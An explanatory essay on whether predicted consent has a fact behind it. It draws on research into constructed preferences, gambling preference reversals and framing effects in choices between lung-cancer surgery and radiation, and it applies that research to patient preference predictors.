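# Constructed preferences and whether there is a fact of consent before anyone asks

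## What it means to predict that someone would consent

Predicted consent is a forecast that a person would agree to something if asked. Relatives and doctors make such forecasts when a patient cannot speak, and researchers have begun to build computer programs that make them too. But a large body of psychological research suggests that people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks them. If so, it is unclear what could make a forecast true when nobody has asked the person.

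A woman lies unconscious in a hospital. Her heart may stop during the night, and she never told anyone whether she would want the staff to try to restart it. A program estimates a 70% chance that she would say yes to resuscitation, but the staff cannot wake her to check. What does the 70% measure?

A patient preference predictor of the kind that Rid and Wendler proposed uses a patient's characteristics and data on which treatment preferences go with them. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, give the example of a sixty-five-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, who might or might not want intensive care. The program would compare her demographic profile with the survey answers of thousands of similar people. In the simplest case, a 70% prediction that she would consent means that about 70 in every 100 people like her answered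 yes, and it takes a further inference to reach a conclusion about her.

The figure can be read as a degree of belief, meaning how confident the staff should be that the woman would have said yes. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone with a degree of belief of 0.7 should pay at most 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. But there must be some way to settle the bet. This one pays out if the woman would have said yes, which leaves open what would make that true.

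### Preferences and ways of asking

A preference is a particular person's comparison of value, as when a woman prefers resuscitation to dying without it. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations", which distinguishes them from matters of fact and from claims about what is better in general. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. They point out that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as winning a particular lottery prize.

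Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to state or show a preference, such as asking them to choose, set a price, give a rating or answer interview questions. Classical theories of rational choice assume that equivalent procedures give the same ranking of the options, which is called procedure invariance. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic compares this to weighing. The same object should turn out heavier whether two objects are placed in the pans of a balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale. Preferences often fail this test. People may rank two options one way when they choose between them and the opposite way when they assign a number to each.

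Failures of this sort led decision researchers to the idea of a constructed preference, which a person forms when asked rather than retrieves from memory. Slovic opens with a passage in which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler use a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of values. Values could exist the way body temperature does, with people reporting them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias, like the umpire who calls pitches as he sees them. People could know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table, like the umpire who calls pitches as they are. Or people could form their values when asked, like the umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted this last view best.

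Slovic applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments. Someone who has ordered tea every morning for thirty years presumably doesn't need to construct a preference, but a patient facing a choice she has never thought about may have to. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor who informs the patient, frames the options and asks for a decision is therefore helping to construct her preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating her.

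### Consent, hypothetical and predicted

Consent makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. This is true whether consent is an act, as most of the writers below think, or a state of mind. A substantial intervention in a capable adult's body is normally impermissible without her consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this holds even when the intervention would help her and her physicians recommend it.

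Someone can say yes without consenting. In *Consent* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), A. John Simmons argues that consent binds only if the person knows the crucial facts, intends to consent, is competent and acts voluntarily, and if the content of the agreement is acceptable. In most legal systems, for example, nobody can validly agree to become a slave. A program that learns from ticks on a survey therefore predicts whether someone would say yes, but not whether that yes would meet these conditions.

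Hypothetical consent is consent a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions, which differ from case to case. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives three examples. An unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion would have agreed to it had she been conscious. A citizen who never accepted the authority of the state would have done so had he been rational. A walker heading for an unstable bridge would have agreed to someone holding him back had he known it was unstable.

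Simmons sorts hypothetical consent along similar lines. It can be ideal (what fully rational people would agree to), counterfactual (what real people could or would have agreed to if pressed for an answer) or dispositional (what real people would have agreed to if they had been able). He thinks only the dispositional kind, which covers the unconscious patient, justifies anything by consent. An appeal to ideal or counterfactual consent is instead an argument that an arrangement is good or acceptable, whatever anyone agrees to.

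Predicted consent is an estimate of hypothetical consent, and it can be wrong only if there is a fact about whether the person would consent. In medicine, such estimates are used to apply the rule of substituted judgment. Under this rule, when a patient cannot decide, a surrogate, often a relative, should make the decision the patient would have made. Wilkinson and colleagues divide the rule into a counterfactual question and a normative claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she had the capacity, and the claim is that the ethical choice is the one that matches the answer. The claim can guide a surrogate only to the extent that the question has an answer.

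### Four things a prediction might aim at

The woman may have made up her mind years ago and told nobody, in which case a prediction about her would be about a view she already holds. Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which a person is currently thinking about, from standing beliefs, which persist when she isn't thinking about them. On one common picture, a standing belief is a representation stored in memory, and a settled preference about resuscitation could be stored in the same way. But some standing beliefs are easier to recall than others, and different prompts trigger recall differently, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. So even a stored view might not produce the same answer for every questioner.

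Suppose instead that the patient never considered resuscitation. She may still have a disposition to answer one way or the other. A sleeping runner is still someone who runs a six-minute mile, because there are conditions under which she would do it. In the same sense, an unconscious patient can still be someone who would accept resuscitation. Some philosophers think that having a view just is having tendencies to speak, act and feel in certain ways, and that it requires no inner record. Others allow that people implicitly believe whatever follows quickly from what they explicitly believe. For example, almost everyone believes that the number of planets is less than 11, though few have ever thought it. Similarly, a woman who is convinced that doctors must prolong life at any cost may implicitly believe that they should resuscitate her. Whichever account is right, a disposition shows itself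 only in suitable circumstances, which people usually leave vague. The person must, for example, understand the language and want to be frank.

*The answer under stated conditions of asking* is more specific than a disposition because it is a single event. The conditions are who asks, when and in what words, what information the person has, and what state of mind they are in. One might predict what the woman would say if a doctor she trusted asked her on a quiet afternoon, after a ten-minute explanation, while she was free of pain. A disposition covers many possible occasions and allows exceptions, so someone disposed to accept treatment may still refuse it on a bad night.

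The choice a patient would actually make can differ from the choice that fits her values, and this matters to those who design predictors. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, discuss a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept her from consenting to intravenous drugs. They hold that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits her deeper preferences and values, despite her refusal. Survey data complicate prediction further because they record answers to hypothetical scenarios. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) concede in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that such answers do not necessarily reflect what people choose in actual situations.

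A prediction might also be about *an act of consent*, in which the woman nods, signs or says yes and by doing so gives permission. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, stress the difference between such an act and a likely preference. They cite the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, for whom a competent patient's informed choice is "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". A prediction of the woman's act can come true in the ordinary way if she wakes tomorrow and the doctor asks her, but if she never wakes, it can only be about an act she would have performed.

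### Not knowing the answer, and there being no answer to know

The simplest reason for a prediction below 100% is ignorance. If a man has refused resuscitation in a letter nobody has read, a program might report a 70% chance that he would consent when in fact he would not. This ignorance may be permanent. Earp and colleagues note that there may be no record of the patient's wishes, that she cannot confirm a guess, that she may die, and that if she recovers, what she says then may differ from what she would have said before. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, a systematic review, found that conceptual studies mainly treat the task as a problem of knowledge. But a fact can exist even if nobody ever learns it, such as the number of people who crossed London Bridge on 1 May 1700.

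Other cases look the same from outside, but there is no fact about whether the person would consent. In one such case, the question is incomplete. A tenant would let a photographer into his flat if she wrote a week ahead, but would refuse if she knocked on the door unannounced. The question of whether he would let her in has no answer until someone specifies how she asks, and then it may have a definite one.

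Fixing the conditions may not be enough, because the answer may still be unsettled. A diner cannot decide between the fish and the lamb. If the same waiter could come to her table at the same moment many times over, she would order the fish seven times out of ten. Nothing about her before he arrives determines which she will order on the night, so only the chance can be predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences allows for both this case and the letter in the drawer. A gap in someone's ranking of options may be resolvable in exactly one way, because a complete ranking lies behind it and reflection or observation would reveal it. It may also be resolvable in several ways, which leaves the outcome undetermined. Some gaps cannot be resolved at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of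 the giant panda. If the woman in the hospital is in that position about resuscitation, the 30% left over from the program's 70% includes some chance that she would have said "I don't know".

Relative to any conditions that people can specify, there is only a chance that the diner will order a given item. This is true even if her brain settles her order in advance, because the conditions that settle it would include details that no waiter, doctor or programmer could state.

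A single survey cannot show whether people's answers are unsettled or are fixed but unknown to the program. If 70 of 100 people who resemble the woman say yes, perhaps 70 had a fixed yes and 30 a fixed no, and the program does not know which group she belongs to. Or each of the 100 could have had a 70% chance of saying yes. Only asking the same people again can distinguish these cases. If their answers are fixed, everyone will give the same answer again. If each answer is a fresh draw, a person gives the same one twice with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so retest agreement, the share of answers that stay the same, falls to about 58%. Actual retest figures are harder to interpret because people remember what they said and sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

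In the remaining case, the preference is settled but the act has not occurred. A woman decides to sign a petition but arrives after the organisers have packed up. Everybody may know that she wanted to sign, but her name is not on the petition.

A doctor who acts on the 70% figure should care which of these situations she is in. If she only lacks information, she has reason to telephone the sister and search for the letter, and a better program might move the figure towards 0 or 100. If the question is incomplete, more data will not help until someone decides which way of asking should count, and that decision needs its own justification. If the answer is unsettled, 70% may be as good a figure as any program could give, and she has to decide what a 70% chance permits her to do. If the act of consent is missing, even a certain prediction does not give her the patient's consent, so any permission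 to go ahead must come from somewhere else.

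## Two bets that the same person ranks in opposite orders

The best-known failures of procedure invariance come from gambling experiments in which people choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Choosing between gambles is very different from deciding about resuscitation, but the odds and payoffs are stated, and a researcher can present the same options to the same person in two ways within about an hour.

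Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with almost the same expected value, the average amount a bet would pay per play over a long run. In each pair, the safe bet offered a high chance of a modest win, and the long shot offered a lower chance of a large win. Their earlier work suggested that people attend mostly to probabilities when they choose between bets and mostly to amounts of money when they price them. If so, many people should choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher.

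### One student's answers

An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives a male college student's answers to one such pair, with payoffs in points. The safe bet had 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one chance in 36 of losing 100. Its expected value was (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36, or about 386 points. The long shot had 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 in 36 of losing 150, for an expected value of (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36, or about 385.

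The student faced this choice three times and took the safe bet every time. He also priced each bet three times. He always bid 400 points for the safe bet, the most he could win from it. He bid 500, then 650, then 550 for the long shot.

These answers contradict each other if, as economists assume, a person's price for a bet is the sum he finds exactly as good as the bet. His last prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. On that definition, he finds 400 points as good as the safe bet, which he prefers to the long shot. He finds the long shot as good as 550 points, which are better than 400. Together, these imply that 400 points are better than 400 points.

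Few people would give up the assumption that more points are better than fewer, and the student made the same choice three times. That leaves two assumptions that may have failed. One is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other is procedure invariance, which here requires the student's prices and choices to rank the bets in the same order.

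Someone who stands by such answers can lose money indefinitely, through what economists call a money pump. An experimenter who owns both bets sells the student the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, which the student prefers, and then buys the safe bet back for 400. The student is down 150 points, the experimenter owns both bets again, and they can start over.

Even so, his answers were fairly steady. His price for the long shot varied by 150 points but never came near 400. After the first round, a forecaster could have said with some confidence which bet he would choose next time and which he would price higher, but could not have said which bet he preferred without specifying a procedure. He is more like the tenant, whose answer depends on how the photographer asks, than the diner, who might order either dish.

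### How often people reverse

In the first of the 1971 experiments, 173 male undergraduates made their choices, did about an hour of other work and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. No money was at stake. Of these students, 73% put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Safe-bet choices averaged 3.10 when the later prices conflicted with them and 3.06 when the prices matched them, so indifference between the bets does not explain the conflict.

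Carelessness does not explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it, at one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. If *p* is the probability that someone truly favours the safe bet, the observed answers determine *p*(1 − *p*). That product cannot exceed 0.25, but it came out at 0.27 or more in all three experiments, so no value of *p* fits. Such errors would also produce many more reversals in the opposite direction than the experimenters saw.

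A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, asked students for the most they would pay to play each bet. Reversals were less common, largely because these buyers priced long shots slightly below expected value on average, whereas sellers in the first experiment had priced them $3.56 above it. Under utility theory, the standard account, people choose whatever has the highest expected value to them. The theory allows some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet changes what the person stands to win, but it rules them out for selling prices, where they were more common.

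The third experiment used real money. Each of 14 men received lengthy instructions individually, gave every answer three times and then played for winnings of between 80 cents and $8. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to generate an offer. If the offer matched or beat the man's price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. His price affected whether he sold but not the amount he was offered, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Eleven of the 14 reversed at least once. When the experimenter pointed out the inconsistency, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt. One participant explained that his view of the long shot changed when he priced it "because it wasn't being compared with something".

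Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran the experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas and published the results in a journal the following year. A professional dealer ran the game on the casino's balcony for ten weeks. Each player bought 250 chips with their own money and chose what a chip was worth. Forty-four people, including seven casino dealers and a sheep rancher, completed 53 games. Only three games were played at 25 cents a chip, the stake given in Slovic's later review, and most players chose five cents. Even so, one player won $83.50 and another lost $82.75.

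| Setting | Price asked for | Of those choosing the safe bet, share pricing the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, share pricing the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money | Selling | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, own money | Selling | 81% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of answers rather than of people. The casino game also included bets that players could expect to lose, each a mirror image of a favourable one. A desire to gamble could explain why players set high selling prices for attractive long shots, since a high price makes them more likely to keep the bet and play it. With bad bets, the same desire would work against the predicted reversal. Players chose the bad long shot over its partner 112 times, and in 76% of those cases they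 still paid more to get rid of it. This result is somewhat less certain, because the analysis left out about a third of the responses to bad bets, mostly cases where a player priced one bet in a pair as desirable and the other as undesirable.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. According to Slovic, their 1979 experiments addressed thirteen possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid people according to their answers, allowed them to say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions. Among those who chose the safe bet in their first experiment, the reversal rate was 56% without such payments and 70% with them. Other economists then raised the payoffs or put the cash on the desk in front of participants. Reversals became less common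 in some of these studies but did not go away.

### Which assumption fails

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) found a way to tell the two explanations apart by adding a sum of cash to the choices. Suppose someone had offered the student 475 points, which lies between his two prices. He would surely take the 475 points over the safe bet, which can pay at most 400. If he preferred the long shot to the 475 points, his choices would violate transitivity, because he would prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to the points, and the points to the safe bet. If he preferred the 475 points to the long shot, his choices would be consistent, and the reversal would come from his price of 550 for the long shot, which was higher than his choices could justify.

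With other bets, a person might also underprice the safe bet by naming a low price and then turning down a larger sum for it. Tversky and his colleagues looked for all of these patterns. Slovic reports that reversals made up the usual 40 to 50% of responses, and only 10% of them involved intransitive choices. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals. Several economists had tried to save the theory by dropping transitivity, but this result suggests that the main problem was its assumption of procedure invariance.

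"Overpricing" here means only that the price is high compared with the person's choices. The data are equally consistent with people pricing the long shot correctly and choosing it too rarely.

### Why a money question favours money

The leading explanation is that an attribute of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone pricing a bet starts with the amount they could win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The adjustment is usually too small, which has little effect on the price of a bet that wins 35 times in 36 but makes the price much too high for one that loses most of the time. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare their odds directly.

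The second experiment of 1971 supports this account. The bigger the long shot's possible loss relative to the safe bet's, the more often people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82 across the 49 pairs), but this difference had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two possible wins affected prices (0.55) but had almost no relation to choices (−0.03).

Later experiments tested the explanation more directly. When Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky replaced cash prizes with prizes such as a week's pass to every cinema in town, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The drop was large, but matching units cannot explain all the reversals. Reversals also occur when the options involve no chance. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, yet 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. Another study recorded where people looked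 on a computer screen. Those who reversed spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not reverse showed little difference.

Choosing introduces its own bias towards whichever option is better on the most important attribute, perhaps because that choice is easy to justify. In one problem about road safety, 67% chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Anyone predicting consent therefore has no reason to treat choices as a neutral measure of what people want and prices as a distortion of it.

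### Constructed, discovered, inherent or basic

Slovic draws on the work of John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson to argue that preferences are constructed. They describe a decision maker who has several strategies, such as eliminating whatever the options have in common or relying on one important attribute, and picks one to suit the task. In *Constructive consumer choice processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) attribute this to limited mental capacity, which often leaves consumers without well-defined preferences.

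Reversals alone do not show that preferences are constructed, just as two thermometers that disagree do not show that a patient has no temperature. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves wrote in their casino paper that mental shortcuts can "do an injustice" to a person's "underlying system of values", which assumes that there is such a system. The case for construction is stronger when we ask which measure to trust. Doctors can check a thermometer against others and against known physical standards, but nobody has found a way to learn how someone ranks two bets without having them choose, price, rate or do something similar.

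Plott instead proposed, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), that people have coherent preferences but have to discover them through practice and feedback, so their first answers to an unfamiliar question are a poor guide to those preferences. He had already conceded, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but argued for keeping it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

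Two teams of researchers finally eliminated preference reversals, in 1990 and 1994, using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This is some evidence for discovery, but people who lose money whenever two of their answers conflict have good reason to make them consistent, whether or not there is anything to discover. Discovery requires that each person would end up at the same value wherever they started.

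Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a rare wine above an ordinary one. Ariely and his colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, because the order of the prices made sense while their level depended on an irrelevant number. In another experiment, students named the payment they would need to listen to an annoying noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap persisted over nine rounds of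 listening, although it should have closed if the students were discovering how much they minded the noise.

Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary consumer goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and also found a weaker effect than the original. Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021) combined the studies of how arbitrary numbers affect prices and found a moderate average effect. An irrelevant number can evidently shift what people will pay, but a difference as large as $16 versus $56 is not typical, and the persistence of the gap in one experiment is weak evidence against discovery.

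Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar who had produced some of the classic evidence for construction, argued in 2008 that his field had gone too far. He held that people also have inherent preferences, which he defined as "stable preference components or dispositions" that exist before anyone tests them. They may lie dormant until the person meets something that suits them, as happened to Simonson with a pillow. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, give the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate but has a disposition towards sweet food, and who prefers chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. They also describe a formula from Tversky and Simonson that combines the two ideas:

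*V*(*x*, *S*) = *v*(*x*) + *θ g*(*x*, *S*)

*V* is the value a person places on option *x* when it belongs to a set of options *S*. *v* is the part of that value that stays the same in every situation, *g* is the part that depends on the other options, and *θ* is the weight on *g*. If *θ* is zero, the other options make no difference. If *θ* is large, someone who knows a person's *v* perfectly may still fail to predict what they will choose.

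Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008), in *Preference construction and preference stability*, reply that theories of construction never excluded stable preferences and that it is unclear what "inherent" means. They add that context can affect how much people enjoy something as well as how much they expect to, so enjoyment is not an independent check. Kivetz and colleagues side with Simonson but admit that it is currently hard to test whether a particular choice came from a disposition or from the situation. Simonson may always have been disposed to like that pillow, or something about the shop may have made him like it.

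This is a serious weakness if the aim is to explain one choice after the fact. It matters less for forecasts, where positing a disposition is justified if it predicts answers across several ways of asking. Even reversals depend on some stable preferences, since the money pump works only because the participant reliably wants more points.

Baruch Fischhoff (1991) suggested that people may have settled basic values but not specific ones, which makes sense of this reversal. They know that they like money, dislike losing and want good odds. When a question combines these in an unfamiliar way, they have to work out an answer from their basic values, and how they do so depends on the question. On this reading, the student had no settled view of how much to trade winnings for better odds, and each procedure led him to form one. That fits the gambling results better than the claim that he had no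 relevant values or that he had a complete ranking and misreported it. It also fits the students who agreed about which wine was better but whose prices followed their social security numbers.

### When preferences hold steady

If missing exchange rates are the problem, preferences should be steady when one option is better in every respect the person cares about, since no exchange rate is needed. They should also become steadier as people get used to making the trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested how this happens using unpleasant noise, a product nobody had experience of buying. Eighty-four undergraduates were to earn points for listening to sounds that varied in loudness and length. In a first stage, some only read descriptions of the sounds, and some read the descriptions and listened. Others chose from pairs in which one option was plainly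 better, and the rest chose from pairs that forced a trade-off, such as more points for a louder noise. All then compared ten new sounds, two at a time. Preferences settled fastest among those who had faced trade-offs. In two further studies, making a choice and choosing repeatedly also increased stability.

Hoeffler and Ariely compare a father-to-be shopping for his first pushchair with a mother who has already owned a heavy one. He notices that pushchairs differ in weight but does not know whether heavy ones are steadier or just harder to push. She knows she wants a light one and rules out the rest. She would answer a question about weight in much the same way however a shop assistant phrased it, while his answer might depend on which models stood side by side.

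Practice does not always prevent reversals. They were widespread among the casino's players, who included professional dealers, although the paper does not report the dealers' answers separately. Gambling experience may be little help to someone who has never had to put a price on a bet. The way a researcher lays out the possible prices can also matter. *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* (2019) describes people who switched between cautious and adventurous choices depending on how the sure sums on offer were spaced.

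A patient who has been on dialysis for three years resembles the mother with the heavy pushchair, at least when deciding whether to continue. She has lived with the tiredness and the lost afternoons and knows what she gets in return. Someone who learned on Monday that his kidneys are failing may care just as much about time with his family and freedom from machines, but may never have had to trade one for the other. A program could check whether people like him rank treatments in the same order when they choose between them as when they rate each one separately. If they do, it may not matter much which method the program uses. If not, a forecast of what he prefers is incomplete until it specifies how somebody would ask him.

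## Surgery or radiation: consent that turns on the wording

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because of how the same facts are worded. The gamblers reversed their preferences when they moved from choosing to pricing, though the description of each bet stayed the same. In a framing experiment, everyone chooses and only the description varies. The best-known medical example concerns lung cancer, where agreeing to surgery means allowing a surgeon to open the patient's chest.

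In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked 238 outpatients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients in 100 were alive at each stage, and others read how many had died.

| Of 100 people treated | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
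|---|---|---|
| Just after treatment | 90 alive, 10 dead | 100 alive, none dead |
| After one year | 68 alive, 32 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive, 66 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

Surgery carries an immediate risk of death but leaves more people alive after five years than radiation does. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 82% of those who read the survival figures chose surgery, compared with 56% of those who read the mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students trained in statistics than among clinic patients. According to *Puzzle*, an article on Statistics.com, 84% of doctors chose surgery when given the survival figures and 50% when given the mortality figures.

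Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%, although the two are the same change. People could avoid this effect by translating every description into one standard form before they choose, but they do not do so spontaneously. They do make a similar correction in vision, where a white circle still looks white and round from an angle in dim light.

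More people also chose surgery when the researchers named the two treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, and when they gave life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at each stage. Someone who reacts to the names is not necessarily inconsistent, because the word "surgery" brings to mind an anaesthetic, a scar and the removal of a tumour, none of which is in the table.

### When the effect shrinks

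Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, a third of them studying medicine and a third statistics. Surgery was chosen by 81% under the survival wording and only 20% under the mortality wording, with a clear effect in every group. But several students who read the mortality figures complained that something was wrong with the sums. The figures are cumulative, so the 32 people who have died within a year include the 10 who died during treatment. These students had added the cumulative figures, getting 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 among 100 radiation patients. This mistake made surgery look deadlier in the long run, although the correct totals are 66 deaths for surgery and 78 for radiation.

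Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the mortality figures so that readers could safely add them: 10 die during surgery, 22 more within a year and 34 more within five years. Among 180 new students, 64% of those given the old figures chose surgery under the survival wording and 22% under the mortality wording, the usual gap. With the new figures, 73% chose surgery under the survival wording and 71% under the mortality wording. A third study gave 430 people mortality figures only. Of those who read the cumulative version, 17% chose surgery, compared with 69% and 59% of those who read two clearer versions. Among people who chose radiation after reading the cumulative version, 45% gave its long-term results as their reason, although those results are worse than surgery's.

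Much of this famous effect may therefore be a misunderstanding, and people who read the figures correctly mostly wanted surgery whichever wording they saw. It is less certain that misreading explains the original 1982 result, where the gap was 26 percentage points, or 17 on the overall figures that Macchi and Zulato quote. The gap in their own first study was 61 points, so the Italian text may have confused more people. They also acknowledge that participants may have made up their reasons after choosing. In 2008 Almashat and colleagues found a framing effect even with deaths split into separate intervals, though they tested only 54 people, while Tengs had found none in 1987.

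The wording may matter less to patients who have more than the figures to rely on. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes a study of the same choice between surgery and radiation that found an effect of wording among people who relied on the figures instead of personal experience. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting examined how 100 patients and their physicians decided on additional therapy for breast cancer, and found no significant link between the framing and the treatment chosen. However, the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, so there was too little variation to detect an effect easily.

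Some studies of medical framing change the information patients receive as well as the wording. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations* (2026), American adults read one of three messages about the same scan of a torn knee cartilage. Those who read about damage were more likely to want invasive treatment than those who read about degeneration or read a neutral message. But damage and degeneration suggest different causes, so readers could reasonably draw different conclusions. *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients*, a 2011 article in the physicians' magazine I.M. Matters, reports a study in which treatments looked most beneficial when described by the relative reduction in deaths and least beneficial when described by survival rates. These descriptions were not equivalent either, because a patient who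 hears that a drug halves deaths does not know how many people would have died without it.

### One patient, two answers

Suppose a surgeon tells a man with lung cancer that 90 people in 100 survive an operation, and he agrees to it. He would have refused if she had told him that 10 in 100 die, even though he fully understands that the two statements are equivalent. May she operate?

The philosopher Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that the man's consent does not settle this. The man has waived his right not to be cut open under one description, but he is disposed to keep it under another that is equally relevant to his decision. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* quotes Hanna, who found it hard to believe that permission could depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked".

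If the surgeon cannot rely on a yes because the man would have said no to the other wording, she cannot treat that no as decisive either. A doctor without valid consent would normally not treat the patient, but without treatment this man's cancer will grow, and radiation requires his consent too. Hanna took the problem as a reason to doubt the importance of consent, and thought doctors should use framing to steer patients towards the medically better option.

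Chwang (2015), in *Consent's Been Framed*, agrees that the man's consent is invalid but compares his situation to ignorance. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing the risk of injury, but can't validly agree to surgery without knowing its risks, because the stakes are usually higher and doctors know so much more than patients. Yet nobody concludes from patients' ignorance that consent is worthless. Doctors explain the risks, and Chwang thinks they should likewise remove framing effects. He considers the objection that the word "mortality" might change what the man values, in which case the man's two answers would not conflict. He replies that it is irrational to change one's values because of a word.

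*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* defends the man's consent as valid. Nobody threatened or deceived him, and people consent for trivial reasons all the time. A waiter who mentions the salad special cannot refuse to bring it just because the customer would have ordered steak if he had mentioned that instead. The comparison is imperfect, because mentioning the steak tells the customer about another dish, while the second description of the operation tells the man nothing new. A stronger argument is that competent adults are entitled to be irrational, so overriding the man's choice because the wording swayed him would be paternalistic. *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* also holds that a tendency to reverse one's choice when the description changes does not in itself invalidate consent.

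This defence depends on the man having answered. His yes gives the surgeon a reason to act on it even if her choice of words was arbitrary. If he were unconscious, his relatives would have two conflicting hypothetical answers and no actual answer to decide between them. Someone can therefore believe that framing doesn't invalidate actual consent and still think it is a serious problem for predicted consent.

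The same article recommends that doctors frame the choice towards whatever best achieves what the patient wants. That is good advice if his wants settle the choice. A man who hopes above all to see his granddaughter finish school in five years has a reason to choose surgery, and one who must be alive next month to sign over the family business has a reason to choose radiation. But if a patient wants both and has never weighed one against the other, the surgeon can't tell which treatment to steer him towards.

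### Showing both wordings

The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp recommended giving patients both descriptions. Chwang objects that the man may fix on whichever comes first, agreeing after "90% survival, 10% mortality" and refusing after "10% mortality, 90% survival". A pie chart avoids the words, but a patient whose eye goes to red may answer differently depending on whether red stands for the living or the dead. Even with an unbiased chart, two patients might both say yes when only one of them, on reflection, wants the operation. Chwang also thinks it doesn't help to ask what the man would choose if he were immune to framing, because nobody can easily tell and doctors generally need actual consent.

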